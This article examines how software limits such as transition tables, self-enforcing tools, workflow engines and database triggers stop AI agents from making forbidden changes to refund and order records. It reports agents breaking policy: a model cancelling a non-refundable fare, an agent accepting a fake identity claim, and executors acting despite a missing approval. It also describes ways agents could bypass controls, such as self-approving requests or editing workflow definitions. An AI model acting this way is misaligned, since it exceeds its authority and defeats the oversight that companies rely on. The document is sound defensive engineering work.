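# State-transition rules as hard limits on AI agents in business systems

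## Status fields, permitted transitions and agents that act on records

Business records such as refunds, orders and support tickets usually have a status, a database field that holds a word like "approved" or "paid". Companies have rules about which status may follow which. For example, a shop will not pay a refund that nobody has approved or cancel one that it has already paid. For decades, clerks made these changes through forms, and programmers wrote many of the rules into the software behind the forms. Companies now also give this work to AI agents, language models that act on other software by calling tools, often over many steps. An agent usually gets the rules as written instructions, which it can break.

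A hard limit is a rule that software outside the model enforces, so a forbidden change fails regardless of the model's output. Rules about status work well as hard limits because a program can look up the current status and compare it with a short list. Researchers have only begun to measure how many violations such limits catch and how much legitimate work they obstruct.

### How an agent changes a record

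A language model only produces text. To change a refund's status, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with specific arguments, such as `set_status(refund="R-1042", new="paid")`. An ordinary program around the model reads the request, runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes another call or a message to the customer.

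A company can put a rule in the model's instructions or enforce it in code. The simplest option is to add a sentence to a policy document that the model reads before the conversation starts, but this only changes what the model is likely to write. The company can instead put the rule in the function or the database, as a line of code that checks the refund's status and stops if that status doesn't allow the request. This check runs the same way even if the model has misread something or a customer has persuaded it to break the rule.

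An AI agent can apply the same policy inconsistently. OpenRouter, which sells access to many firms' models, publishes transcripts of simulated airline support on its *τ²-Bench* page. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a basic economy fare bought more than 24 hours earlier without insurance. The policy forbids this, but OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, looked up the booking, cancelled it and promised a $208 refund. In another run with the same instructions, the model cited the 24-hour rule and refused.

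### A state machine for refunds

A state machine is a finite list of states with a starting state and the permitted moves between states. Formally it has five parts, M = (S, A, s₀, F, T):

- S is a finite set of states.
- A is a finite set of actions.
- s₀ is the state in S where every record starts.
- F is the subset of S where a record's history ends, the final states.
- T is the transition relation, a set of triples (s, a, s′). A triple belongs to T when action a may take a record from state s to state s′.

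T forbids whatever it leaves out. Whoever writes the rules therefore lists the allowed moves and does not have to foresee every bad one.

Take a company whose refunds have six states: requested, verified, approved, paid, denied and cancelled. Every refund starts as requested. The actions are verify, approve, pay, deny and cancel, and the final states are paid, denied and cancelled. The permitted moves look like this:

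| From | To requested | To verified | To approved | To paid | To denied | To cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| requested | – | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| verified | no | – | yes | no | yes | yes |
| approved | no | no | – | yes | no | yes |
| paid | no | no | no | – | no | no |
| denied | no | no | no | no | – | no |
| cancelled | no | no | no | no | no | – |

Six states give 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs of distinct states, of which this company permits 8 and forbids 22. Fifteen of the forbidden pairs start in a final state, such as paid to cancelled. The other seven include the expensive mistakes, such as requested to paid. They also include approved to denied, which another company could reasonably permit. This company instead has to cancel the refund if it changes its mind after approval.

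In the table, a refund can become paid only from approved, and approved only from verified. Every refund starts as requested, so it must pass through verified and approved before it can be paid, however many steps the agent takes and in whatever order it tries them. Computer security has long used the same argument by induction. If a system starts in an acceptable state, and every permitted step from an acceptable state leads to another, the system never leaves the acceptable states.

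The proof holds only if every write to the status field goes through the check. An agent with a second tool that edits database rows directly can bypass the check. The table also guarantees only that somebody set the status to "verified", and they could have done so without looking at the receipt.

### Guards, and a rule that no table can decide

The table takes account of the current status and the proposed one. Many rules need more than that. Suppose that only a manager may approve a refund over $500. The move from verified to approved is then sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and the company has to attach a guard, a condition on data, role or time that must hold before the transition goes through. Write r for the data in the record, u for the user or agent making the request and t for the time. A guard is a function g(r, u, t) that returns true or false, and the software carries out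 a transition only if its triple is in T and its guard returns true. For approvals:

g(r, u, t) = (amount in r ≤ $500) or (role of u = manager)

This guard uses data and role, while the airline's 24-hour rule uses time, comparing the moment of booking with the present. How well a guard works depends on where its inputs come from. A role check can limit the agent if the software takes the role from the login under which the agent runs, but if the agent supplies the role as an argument in its own tool call, the guard checks only what the agent has written about itself.

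A third rule might be to approve only credible claims. If a customer writes that the parcel arrived empty, no field in the database records whether that is true, so no guard can check it. The company could add a "credible" field for a guard to check, but somebody would have to fill it in, and if the agent did so, the guard would confirm only that the agent had judged the claim credible. The company could instead replace the rule with one that software can check, such as at most three claims a year, each with a photograph. That rule would reject an honest customer's fourth claim for a broken parcel, while still allowing false claims from anyone who stayed within the limit and supplied photographs.

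*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) defines a rule as "state-decidable" if a program can settle it from the current state of the database and the arguments of the call. The status table and the $500 rule meet this definition, but rules that require judging credibility, interpreting the law or resolving an ambiguity do not.

### Permissive and self-enforcing tools

A state-decidable rule limits an agent only if software enforces it, and many tools do not. Reddy and colleagues distinguish permissive tools from self-enforcing ones. A permissive tool carries out any well-formed call, even one that company policy forbids. Their example is an airline's cancellation function, which checks that the reservation exists and then sets its status to cancelled, whatever the fare class, timing or insurance. A self-enforcing tool itself checks whether the call complies with policy.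 For instance, a retail shop's cancellation function confirms that the order is still pending and that the reason is valid. If either check fails, it returns an error and changes nothing.

When the agent makes a mistake, the self-enforcing tool returns an error message to the model's input, so the agent can try something else. The permissive tool reports success, so the agent tells the customer that the request went through, and the transcript shows no error even though the database is wrong. Reddy and colleagues call this a silent wrong state, and they found that it made up most of one small model's failures on airline tasks.

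Agents do not always recover from an error, though. In one of OpenRouter's transcripts, gpt-4o-mini submitted a booking whose payments did not add up to the ticket price, then repeated the call dozens of times, getting the same rejection each time, until the run hit its limit of 200 steps.

That rejection came from an airline tool, so "permissive" and "self-enforcing" describe how a tool handles a particular rule. The airline software enforces payment arithmetic but leaves cancellation policy to the agent. It is less clear whether it enforces the passenger count. Reddy and colleagues give a changed count as an example of a silent failure, but in another OpenRouter transcript the airline tool rejects a one-passenger list for a two-passenger booking. Anyone deciding where to add enforcement has to check the tools rule by rule.

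### The 1987 model behind the idea

David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented the idea of self-enforcing tools in computer security in April 1987. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, from a meeting that October, they argued that earlier work had favoured confidentiality, which the defence establishment needed, at the expense of integrity, which businesses needed. Integrity here means that records are correct, which matters more to a bank than who reads them.

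Clark and Wilson's policy rested on well-formed transactions, separation of duties and an audit trail. Well-formed transactions prevent users from editing important data directly and let them change it only through procedures that someone has certified to keep valid data valid. Separation of duties divides a sensitive task among several people so that no one person can complete a fraud alone. The audit trail lets a reviewer reconstruct what happened.

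The refund fits this scheme closely. A status function that consults the table is a well-formed transaction. The $500 guard partly separates duties, but a manager could still approve a refund and then pay it, and a company that objects to this needs another guard to check that the two users are different. Clark and Wilson had in mind human clerks who might be careless or dishonest. Their model doesn't depend on how the clerk reasons, so it carries over easily to language models. *Cordon* (2026), a runtime for agents that cites them, groups an agent's tool calls and their pending effects into one unit, which it can commit or roll back as a whole before anything becomes permanent.

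### τ-bench and its successors

Much of the evidence on agents and company rules comes from one family of tests. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a customer-service desk at an airline and another at an online shop. The agent gets a policy document and a set of tools that read and write a database. A second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see. The retail orders carry statuses such as pending and delivered, and the tools check them. According to the airline's policy document, however, the tools do not check the cancellation rules, so the agent must.

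*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) kept the airline and retail desks and added one for telecom. The airline desk has 50 tasks and a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Retail has 115 tasks and 1,000 orders. Telecom has 114 tasks, and its simulated customer also has tools. To fix a dead data connection, for example, the agent may have to talk the customer through switching off airplane mode. Giving the customer a mock phone also made the simulation more reliable. Barres and colleagues put the simulated customer's error rate at 16% in telecom, with 6% critical errors, compared with 40% and 12% in retail.

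According to OpenRouter, a program scores the airline and retail tasks by replaying the correct tool calls on a fresh copy of the database and comparing the result with the database the agent left behind. It also checks that the agent's messages include any figures the customer needed to be told. The agent scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise. In one run, gpt-4o-mini made five correct changes to bookings but scored 0 because it told the customer the savings were $14,965 instead of $23,553.

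An agent can therefore fail a task without committing an instruction violation, which is an action that breaks a rule the agent was given. The wrong sum, for example, broke no rule about bookings. Conversely, an agent that refuses everything passes every task whose correct outcome is an unchanged database. A refund that goes straight from requested to paid ends with the same status as one that was verified and approved first, so comparing final states will miss the skipped steps unless another field records them.

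Because agents are inconsistent, Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure called pass^k: the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. With n attempts at a task and c successes, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. An agent that succeeds in four attempts out of five scores 4/5 = 80% at k = 1 and 6/10 = 60% at k = 2. At k = 5 it scores zero. For a company that handles the same kind of request thousands of times, the higher values of k are the relevant ones. On the airline tasks, Reddy and colleagues measured gpt-4o-mini at 29.6% for k = 1 and 8.0% for k = 5.

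The answer keys have also contained errors. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline set lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks. In some of them, the key includes cancellations that the policy forbids, so an agent lost points for following the policy. Sierra, the company behind the whole family of benchmarks, released *𝜏³-Bench* on 18 March 2026. It adds a banking desk and voice calls and corrects many of the older tasks. Scores from before and after such corrections are hard to compare.

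GPT-5.1 ranked first on OpenRouter's airline table in late November 2026, with 80.0%. Thirty-nine of the 141 entries scored between 75% and 80%, including some very cheap models. This clustering suggests that the simulated customer and remaining faults in the tasks lower scores, in addition to the models' own mistakes.

### When a rule passes from agent to agent

The τ-bench tests give the whole policy to a single agent. Companies also chain agents together, so that one reviews a case, another writes a plan and a third acts on it. Later agents often have only the previous agent's notes to work from. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens to a mandatory requirement as it passes from one agent to the next.

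The tasks were synthetic office requests, such as sending a vendor summary outside the company while a required security approval is missing. Each task had three stages. First, a reviewer that could see the full policy identified the blocker, meaning the unmet requirement that must stop the action. A second model call then wrote a handoff note. Finally, an executor chose an action from a fixed list, seeing the note and the goal but not the full policy. The main experiment covered 1,296 episodes on six model configurations, and the reviewer found the blocker in all of them. Only the style of handoff varied. The table gives the share of notes that no longer presented the blocker as something that must stop the action, and the share of episodes in which the executor chose a forbidden action.

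| Style of handoff | Episodes | Blocker lost its force | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocker passed on intact (controls) | 336 | 0% | 0% |
| Approval left for the next agent to sort out | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated assurance that the risk is low | 72 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Summary passed through several stages | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Blocker folded into an existing plan | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |
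| Similar past case offered as precedent | 120 | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Summary that kept the fields of the record | 72 | 27.8% | 0% |

The blocker often stayed visible in the note. In one example, the note describes the missing approval as a formality to complete later and includes an instruction for the executor to send the summary. The executor acknowledges that the approval is missing and sends the summary.

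Sun and colleagues then ran 64 notes, nearly all damaged, through two executor set-ups each. Executors chose the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. When the researchers restored the full description of the blocker (that it stops the action, what is missing, who can supply it and what to do meanwhile), the rate fell to zero. When they instead left the notes as they were and added a mild instruction to check for authorisation, the rate was 1.6%.

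Better prompting fixed most of the problem in this setting, which should make the high failure rates less alarming. The executor had been instructed to treat the note as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it, so once a note had reduced the blocker to a caveat, the executor was largely following instructions. Results also varied widely by model. GPT-5.4-mini took no forbidden action in 216 episodes, while one configuration of DS-V4-Pro with reasoning switched on did so in 58.3% of its episodes.

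None of the experiments included a tool that could reject a forbidden call. Every remedy changed what the executor read, and the executor could still choose the forbidden action. If the refund went through the same chain, a reviewer might note that nobody has verified it, a planner might write that verification is a formality, and the last agent might call the payment function while the status in the database is still "requested". A self-enforcing tool would reject the call because it reads the status from the record, not from the planner's note. It can do this only because verification has its own status. If the refund were already approved and the reviewer doubted that the claim was credible, that doubt would appear only in the note, because the six states include no "on hold" to which the reviewer could move the refund.

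## Workflow engines that decide the next step

A workflow engine could hold that doubtful refund without a seventh status. The engine is a program that records each open case's progress through a predefined process and starts the next task itself. A refund can have the status "verified" in the database while its case waits in the engine at a step named "manager reviews the claim", and payment doesn't begin until the manager answers. A self-enforcing tool rejects forbidden moves that the agent proposes, but an engine makes most of the moves itself, so the agent may be unable even to request a forbidden one.

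### One refund in a process engine

Many engines run a diagram. BPMN (Business Process Model and Notation) is a standard way of drawing a process, with boxes for tasks, arrows for their order and diamonds, known as gateways, where the path splits. Camunda's *Processes* page describes how one such engine executes the drawing. Take refund R-1042, for $620, at the company where only a manager may approve more than $500:

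1. The customer's request starts a process instance, the engine's record of this one case. The engine stores the refund number and the amount as variables and places the case at the first task, verification.
2. The engine creates a job for that task and waits. A separate program, the job worker, requests the job, compares the receipt with the order, sets the status to "verified" and reports that it has finished.
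3. The engine moves the case along the arrow to a gateway, which compares the amount with $500. Because $620 is more, the case goes to a manager's task list and waits there.
4. The manager approves, and the status becomes "approved". The engine creates a payment job, whose worker sends the money and sets the status to "paid".

If a worker fails, the case stays at its current step, and the engine can offer the job again. A crash in the verification program therefore delays the refund but can't advance it to payment.

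A case can move only along the arrows in the diagram, just as a status can change only in the ways the transition table lists. If no arrow runs from verification to payment, no case can go directly from one to the other. But the arrows control the order of tasks, while the workers write the statuses. A payment worker with a bug could change an approved refund to "denied", which the table forbids, even though the case had followed every arrow.

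### Engines that run ordinary code

Temporal takes a different approach, called durable execution. The programmer writes the process as a function in a language such as Python, and the engine makes sure the function survives crashes. Phillip builds a document-approval process this way in *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows*. Temporal's server keeps an event history of each case. If the machine running the function crashes, another reruns it from the start, and the engine supplies the recorded results of finished steps until the code reaches the point where it stopped.

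This only works if the code issues the same commands every time. Anything unpredictable, such as a database query or a call to a language model, has to go into a separate function, an "activity", whose result the server records. (It also means that a programmer who edits the process while refunds are halfway through it can break them.)

Temporal doesn't use a diagram, so the code alone determines which transitions are allowed. In Phillip's program, a submitter can resubmit a document only if its status is "rejected", and at most three times. Otherwise the program refuses and gives the document's current status or the resubmission limit as the reason. The withdrawal function doesn't check the current status before setting it to "withdrawn", so a withdrawal that arrived while the program was still finishing an approval could overwrite "approved". This hardly matters in a tutorial, but a refund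 program with the same gap could mark a refund as cancelled just after paying it.

AWS Step Functions is closer to the transition table. A JSON file defines the states and their permitted order, and the engine enforces that order. According to AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP02 Implement workflow orchestration security controls*, Step Functions logs can record every transition with its inputs, outputs and errors, which gives a reviewer the audit trail that Clark and Wilson asked for.

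Enforcing the order of steps doesn't guarantee each step happens only once. Phillip warns that an activity may run again if the worker crashes partway. If the payment worker sends $620 and crashes before reporting it, the engine will offer the job again and the customer may get $1,240, although the refund has moved from approved to paid only once. Phillip's remedies are an idempotency key and a query to the outside system before every change. The key is a label built from the case and the step, which lets the payment service recognise a repeat.

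### Waiting for a manager

Human approval is another step at which the case waits. In Temporal, the program calls a wait function, the server stores the case, and the case uses no computing power until a message or a timer resumes it. Phillip notes that the mechanism is the same for a wait of five seconds or five months. If the approver misses the deadline, the example program passes the request to a backup approver.

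Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* applies the same mechanism to a language model. The model reads a request, such as deleting all test data from a production database, and proposes an action. If the action counts as risky, the program waits for a person to approve it. If no one answers within five minutes, the default limit, the program doesn't carry out the action. The description doesn't specify who decides whether an action is risky. If the model does, a risky action that it misjudges as safe will skip approval, so a fixed rule such as the $500 limit is safer.

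In Step Functions, the task sends out a unique token, perhaps in an email to the manager, and pauses. According to Serverless Land's *Wait for callback*, the task can wait indefinitely and resumes only when a call returns the token and reports success or failure.

The engine can confirm that an approval arrived, but confirming who sent it takes extra work. In Phillip's program, the function that receives decisions stores whatever reaches it, including an approver's email address that the sender has filled in. Phillip's sequence diagram even shows the submitter sending the approval, presumably by mistake, and nothing in that function would stop it. In Temporal's agent example, a short script sends the approval and takes two identifiers and the word "approve". An agent that could run that script and read the identifiers could approve its own request, as could an agent on Step Functions that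 had the token and permission to return it. To keep requesting and approving separate, the company has to check the approver's login before the message reaches the engine, and keep that login away from the agent.

### The model inside one step

A workflow engine limits an agent most tightly when it calls the model within a single step and uses the answer as data. Bulycheva and Schmedders (2026), in *How a structured workflow can rein in AI's rogue agents*, recommend designing the process as if no AI existed, then adding model calls where understanding language helps. In their example, a law firm reviews a contract in a fixed sequence: identify the type of contract, extract the key clauses, compare them with the firm's policy, draft a summary and have a senior lawyer sign it off. The model mainly extracts and drafts. They argue that this design also keeps costs predictable because the number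 of model calls hardly varies, though they offer no measurements of their own.

In the refund process, the model might read the customer's email and return an order number and a reason for the claim. It has no tool that changes a status, so it can't make any of the 22 forbidden moves or choose among the 8 permitted ones.

The model can still get its own step wrong. If the company has it judge whether the receipt matches the order, and it wrongly answers yes, a bad refund reaches "paid" through permitted transitions. A fixed rule placed after the model can catch some of these errors. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides* has a model label user-submitted text as safe, for review or to block, then uses ordinary code to search the text for email addresses, phone numbers and banned words. In the sample output, the model labels a promotional message with an email address as safe.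 The code changes the label to "block" and keeps the model's reasoning for audits. The code can only make a label stricter, so it cannot unblock a harmless message that the model has blocked.

### The model choosing among permitted branches

The company can instead let the model pick the next step from those the current state allows. For a refund at "requested", the engine would offer verify, deny and cancel. The 22 forbidden moves remain impossible because the engine never offers them, but the model now chooses among the permitted ones and can deny a valid claim.

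*Don't Offer What Can't Be Done* (2026) describes a filter of this kind for a family of ten "skills", packaged procedures that a model can activate. Each skill stops early under certain conditions. The filter checks those conditions against the current account and removes every skill that would stop early. The model then activates one of the remaining skills, answers from a knowledge base or asks a clarifying question. If the filter and the skills use the same conditions and fresh data, the filter removes exactly the skills that would have failed anyway, so it prevents pointless attempts but adds no new limit. For example, a payment skill that never stops early would always stay on the list.

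Camunda's engine gives the model a looser choice. A designer puts several activities in an "ad-hoc sub-process", a box in the diagram with no fixed order inside it, and the model uses them as tools. According to Camunda's *AI agents* page, the model can repeat activities, skip some, and run them in any order or in parallel. If a company put verify, approve and pay in the same box, the diagram would no longer stop the model from paying first, so each activity would need its own check. The company can restore the protection by moving payment out of the box and behind a gateway.

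Camunda's example has that layout. An agent reads the notes on an export shipment, looks up a genetic marker and the destination country, obtains a compliance score and returns a decision. A gateway outside the box then sends flagged shipments to a human reviewer and cleared ones to an automatic notification. The agent can't send a flagged shipment down the cleared path, but the gateway acts on the agent's decision, so a shipment that the agent wrongly clears never reaches the reviewer. A designer who wants a check before each tool call can draw the agent's loop in full and put approval steps inside it. Camunda's *AI Agent Task connector* supports this, but it makes the diagram more complicated.

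### The engine as one of the model's tools

The model can also direct the work and call the engine to carry out specific tasks. Temporal's *Part 1* tutorial shows how to offer workflows to a model as long-running tools through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools). An agent might call `start_refund("R-1042")` to start a workflow that would verify the refund, wait for a manager to approve it, and then pay it.

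The agent can't skip a step inside that workflow, and the 22 forbidden moves are still impossible. But it still controls everything outside the workflow. It might tell the customer that the money is on its way without ever starting the refund. It might also refund the wrong order, or start the same refund twice, which only a check at the start of the workflow would catch.

An agent can also run on a workflow engine that doesn't limit the order of its actions. Temporal's AI reference architecture puts the agent's whole loop inside a durable workflow. The program calls the model, acts on the answer and repeats, up to a maximum number of steps per user message. The engine records the steps and can resume after a crash, but the model decides the next step. If the tools are permissive, the agent can pay an unverified refund, and the engine will record the payment but not prevent it.

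### Changes that go around the engine

Like the transition table, an engine limits only the changes that pass through it, whichever design the company picks. Suppose the agent also has a tool that calls the payment service directly, and it pays R-1042 while the case is still at verification. The engine has no record of the payment, so the case continues through verification and approval, and the payment worker pays the customer a second time. An idempotency key wouldn't prevent this, because the agent's payment carried a different key or none. The worker would avoid the second payment by querying the payment service first, as Phillip also advises.

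A workflow engine can decide when an agent that runs on other software starts, but according to Camunda, it can show only what that software reports back. If the agent changes a refund and the software doesn't report it, the change won't appear in the engine's log.

AWS also warns about the process definition itself. An agent whose login has broad workflow permissions may be able to edit the definition and add an arrow from "requested" to "paid". AWS advises companies to restrict who can start, stop or modify each workflow, and to keep the definitions under version control so that every change is recorded. It also warns about inputs that send a case down an unexpected path. If an agent starts the refund with an amount of $62 instead of $620, the refund skips the manager's approval even though the gateway works as designed. The workflow should therefore take the amount from the order record,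 just as a role check should take the role from the login.

The cleanest arrangement gives only the engine's workers the passwords for the database and the payment service. If other programs must write to the same records, the database itself has to reject forbidden changes.

### Salesforce's Agent Graph

Salesforce sells Agentforce, a platform that companies use to build agents for work such as customer service. In *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable*, a July 2026 post on the company's engineering blog, Mui describes a test of an early refund agent. An engineer typed "my very valid and very verified email" instead of proof of identity, and the agent accepted it and prepared the refund.

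Mui concludes that adding instructions to the prompt never solves the problem, while a rigid decision tree fails when a customer phrases something unexpectedly. Salesforce's answer is Agent Graph and its scripting language, Agent Script. Agent Graph represents a business process as nodes, each a separate task, and edges, the transitions between them. Some edges have validation gates, checks that must pass before the process can continue. The refund process begins at an identity node and moves to authorisation, escalation or clarification only after a verification function returns success. The model can vary how it asks for an order number but cannot decide whether the customer is verified.

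This combines two of the designs. The graph fixes the paths between nodes, while the model reasons and uses tools inside each node. A model also does some of the routing. Mui reports that Salesforce uses fine-tuned models of roughly 8 to 32 billion parameters to choose which specialised agent handles a request, and that many of these choices take about 50 milliseconds.

All of this comes from the vendor. Mui claims that the absurd email can no longer get through because "there is no longer anything to persuade". That is plausible for a gated edge, but it depends on the function behind the gate. Sending a code to the address on file is a much stronger check than looking for an @ sign. Only some edges have gates, and Mui also describes tools for finding where a live workflow "drifted from what was expected", which suggests that the graph doesn't determine everything an agent does. The post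 gives no count of violations before and after the change, or of legitimate refunds that the gates held up.

### An escalation floor for new employees

*Governed Agentic Process Automation* (Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti, 2026) does provide counts, from a smaller system. A fixed workflow runs onboarding at a contact-centre company, where each new employee needs accounts, licences and access rights. At three points, a language model chooses from a closed list, and one of those choices is the level of compliance review. The levels, from least to most strict, are standard, enhanced and human approval required. If the model chooses human approval, the workflow marks the sensitive tasks as pending until somebody signs them off.

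The researchers put a floor under this choice. Ordinary code works out the minimum level from the employee's record:

- High data access requires human approval if the person is also a manager, an executive or a contractor.
- High data access alone, or contractor status alone, requires at least enhanced review.
- Everyone else can have standard review.

The workflow then uses whichever is stricter, the model's choice or the minimum:

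executed level = max(model's choice, policy minimum)

If the model's output is unusable, a deterministic rule with the same minimum decides instead. As long as the record and the policy are correct, no case can fall below the minimum, whatever the model returns.

They tried this on 166 synthetic profiles, of which 43 required human approval, with two small open models from 2024, Qwen2.5 and llama3.1.

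| Set-up | Sent for approval, of the 43 that required it | Sent for approval needlessly, of the other 123 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, no model | 43 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 without the floor | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 with the floor | 43 | 0 |
| llama3.1 without the floor | 43 | 10 |
| llama3.1 with the floor | 43 | 8 |

Without the floor, Qwen2.5 chose enhanced review for all 43 sensitive profiles, which was one level too low. Its accuracy on whether a profile needed approval was still 74%, because most profiles didn't need it. Its choice of level also varied between runs for about a quarter of the profiles, and the floor removed that variation. The floor added no model calls, so it added negligible time compared with the minute or so that the models took to process each profile.

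The zero makes Qwen2.5's performance look worse than it was, because the prompt listed the three levels and the employee's details but left out the policy. The model had to guess the company's threshold, and it broke no instruction it had been given. The study therefore shows that a model can't be relied on to work out a company's threshold by itself, which few people would expect it to do. It doesn't show how often the model would have ignored the threshold if told.

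Pacella and colleagues point out that the perfect scores on the 43 with the floor were guaranteed, because the floor, the fixed rule and the answer key all come from the same policy. They also accept that a fixed rule would have been enough for this decision. In one typical run with Qwen2.5, the floor raised 143 of the 166 choices, 43 of them to human approval and 100 from standard to enhanced, so at most 23 of the model's own choices were kept. The researchers see more value for the model in decisions that policy doesn't settle, such as the employee's role profile. On that decision, with no guardrail, Qwen2.5 agreed with the rule-based baseline about half the time.

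The floor can't lower a choice, so it doesn't help when a model is too cautious. The drop from ten needless approvals to eight with llama3.1 must come from variation between runs. At that rate, about one in six approval requests would be unnecessary.

The paper lists further limits. The study covered one process at one company, and the company supplied the profiles, though it also vouched that they were realistic. The paper presents the method's use in other processes as a hypothesis. The guarantee doesn't cover corrupted records, mistakes in the policy, instructions hidden in free text or misuse of tools later in the workflow. The study also didn't measure what happens once a case starts to wait. The workflow would accept a manager's approval even if the manager approved every request without reading it.

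## Database constraints and triggers that reject a forbidden update

The database stores the status, so it can reject a forbidden write from any program, including one that bypasses the workflow engine. The examples use PostgreSQL, a widely used free database, but most other databases have similar features.

### What a CHECK constraint can test

A constraint is a rule stored with a table, and the database rejects any write that would break it. The most general kind, a CHECK constraint, is a true-or-false condition on a row:

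```sql
CREATE TABLE refunds (
  id      text PRIMARY KEY,
  amount  numeric NOT NULL,
  status  text NOT NULL CHECK (status IN
    ('requested','verified','approved','paid','denied','cancelled'))
);
```

This prevents an agent from inventing a status such as "refunded". The NOT NULL is necessary because a CHECK also passes when its condition is null, meaning unknown, according to PostgreSQL's *Constraints* page.

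A CHECK constraint doesn't prevent an update from skipping a step. PostgreSQL supports CHECK conditions only on the new or updated row, and assumes that a condition always gives the same result for the same row. Suppose one update changes R-1042 from approved to paid, and another changes it from requested to paid. Both produce the same new row, so a CHECK constraint has to accept both or reject both.

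The company can get around this by keeping some history in the row. If it adds a column for the approver's name, the condition `status <> 'paid' OR approved_by IS NOT NULL` would block payment of an unapproved refund. As with the role argument in a tool call, this works only if the agent can't fill in that column itself.

### A trigger that compares the old and new rows

A trigger is code stored in the database that runs automatically when a row changes. Unlike a CHECK, it can compare the row before the update with the row after it. The company first stores its eight permitted moves as data:

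```sql
CREATE TABLE refund_transitions (
  old_status text, new_status text,
  PRIMARY KEY (old_status, new_status)
);
INSERT INTO refund_transitions VALUES
  ('requested','verified'), ('requested','denied'),
  ('requested','cancelled'), ('verified','approved'),
  ('verified','denied'), ('verified','cancelled'),
  ('approved','paid'), ('approved','cancelled');
```

The trigger then looks up each proposed move:

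```sql
CREATE FUNCTION check_refund_move() RETURNS trigger AS $$
BEGIN
  IF NEW.status IS DISTINCT FROM OLD.status AND NOT EXISTS (
       SELECT 1 FROM refund_transitions t
       WHERE t.old_status = OLD.status
         AND t.new_status = NEW.status) THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'refund % cannot go from % to %',
      OLD.id, OLD.status, NEW.status;
  END IF;
  RETURN NEW;
END;
$$ LANGUAGE plpgsql;

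CREATE TRIGGER refund_move BEFORE UPDATE ON refunds
  FOR EACH ROW EXECUTE FUNCTION check_refund_move();
```

Suppose that R-1042 is still at "requested" and the agent calls `set_status(refund="R-1042", new="paid")`:

1. The tool's program opens a transaction, a group of changes that the database makes together or not at all. It adds a line to the customer's account history, then sends `UPDATE refunds SET status = 'paid' WHERE id = 'R-1042'`.
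2. The database finds the row, locks it and prepares a new version with the status "paid".
3. Before storing that version, it runs the trigger. OLD.status is "requested" and NEW.status is "paid".
4. The lookup finds no such pair, so the function raises an exception.
5. The transaction fails, and the database undoes all of it, including the line in the account history. This is a rollback. R-1042 is still at "requested".
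6. The tool's program receives the message "refund R-1042 cannot go from requested to paid" and adds it to the model's input.

The last step depends on the tool, which has to pass the error on instead of reporting success.

A rollback also undoes only changes made in the database. If the tool had called the payment service before updating the status, the customer would have the $620 despite the rejection. It is safer to commit the status change first and have a separate worker send the money, although if the transfer then fails, the refund is marked "paid" when the customer has not received the money.

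### Which writes the trigger covers

The trigger applies to updates from the agent, the clerk's form, the workflow engine's payment worker and a programmer's one-off script, so a company that adds a second agent doesn't have to add a second check. By contrast, a gate outside the database covers only the calls that pass through it.

This coverage depends on what each login may do. An agent that only changes statuses needs few rights:

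```sql
REVOKE ALL ON refunds, refund_transitions FROM agent_login;
GRANT SELECT ON refunds, refund_transitions TO agent_login;
GRANT UPDATE (status) ON refunds TO agent_login;
```

With these rights, the agent can't add the pair (requested, paid) to the table of transitions and then move a refund from requested to paid. It also can't temporarily lower an amount to avoid the manager's approval. The login must not own the refunds table, because an owner can disable or delete the trigger.

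The trigger above runs only on updates. An agent that can insert rows could create a refund that is already "paid", so the company would need a second trigger that rejects any new refund that doesn't start at "requested". An agent that can also delete rows could remove a denied refund and create it again with no record of the denial. PostgreSQL's *CREATE TRIGGER* reference lists TRUNCATE, which empties a whole table, as a separate event, so a trigger written for deletions wouldn't cover it. The rights above exclude INSERT, DELETE and TRUNCATE.

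Deleting a row in one table can also delete rows in another. If each refund has a foreign key that links it to an order, the CASCADE option deletes an order's refunds along with the order. The RESTRICT option does not allow an order to be deleted while it has refunds.

When one UPDATE changes many refunds, a row-level trigger runs once for each modified row, according to *Overview of Trigger Behavior* from Crunchy Data, a PostgreSQL support company. An agent therefore can't hide one unapproved refund in a batch of 200. But if the trigger raises an exception for that refund, the whole command is cancelled and the 199 legitimate refunds fail too. Crunchy Data also describes an alternative in which the trigger function returns NULL, which skips that row and lets the others through. The command then succeeds, and unless the tool checks how many rows changed, the agent will tell all 200 customers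 that they have been refunded. For most agents, an error that leaves every refund unchanged is easier to recover from than partial success.

The same trigger can contain guards. An example trigger in the PostgreSQL manual stamps each changed row with the time and the current database login, and a trigger could use that login to enforce the $500 rule. This works only if managers and agents have separate logins. Business software often connects to the database under one shared login, in which case a trigger cannot distinguish a manager from an agent.

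Triggers also don't check rows already in the table. If a refund was improperly marked "paid" last year, it keeps that status. Restoring a backup skips the check too, because PostgreSQL's backup tool recreates triggers only after reloading the data.

Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, list disallowed status changes among the ways agents can corrupt business processes. They consider triggers too heavy for blocking such changes and hard to reason about. In their prototype, FlowGuard, an administrator writes a short rule, for example that a user may become "Verified" only from "Created", and FlowGuard builds it into each incoming command. If an update would break the rule, the row stays unchanged, which has the same drawback as returning NULL from a trigger.

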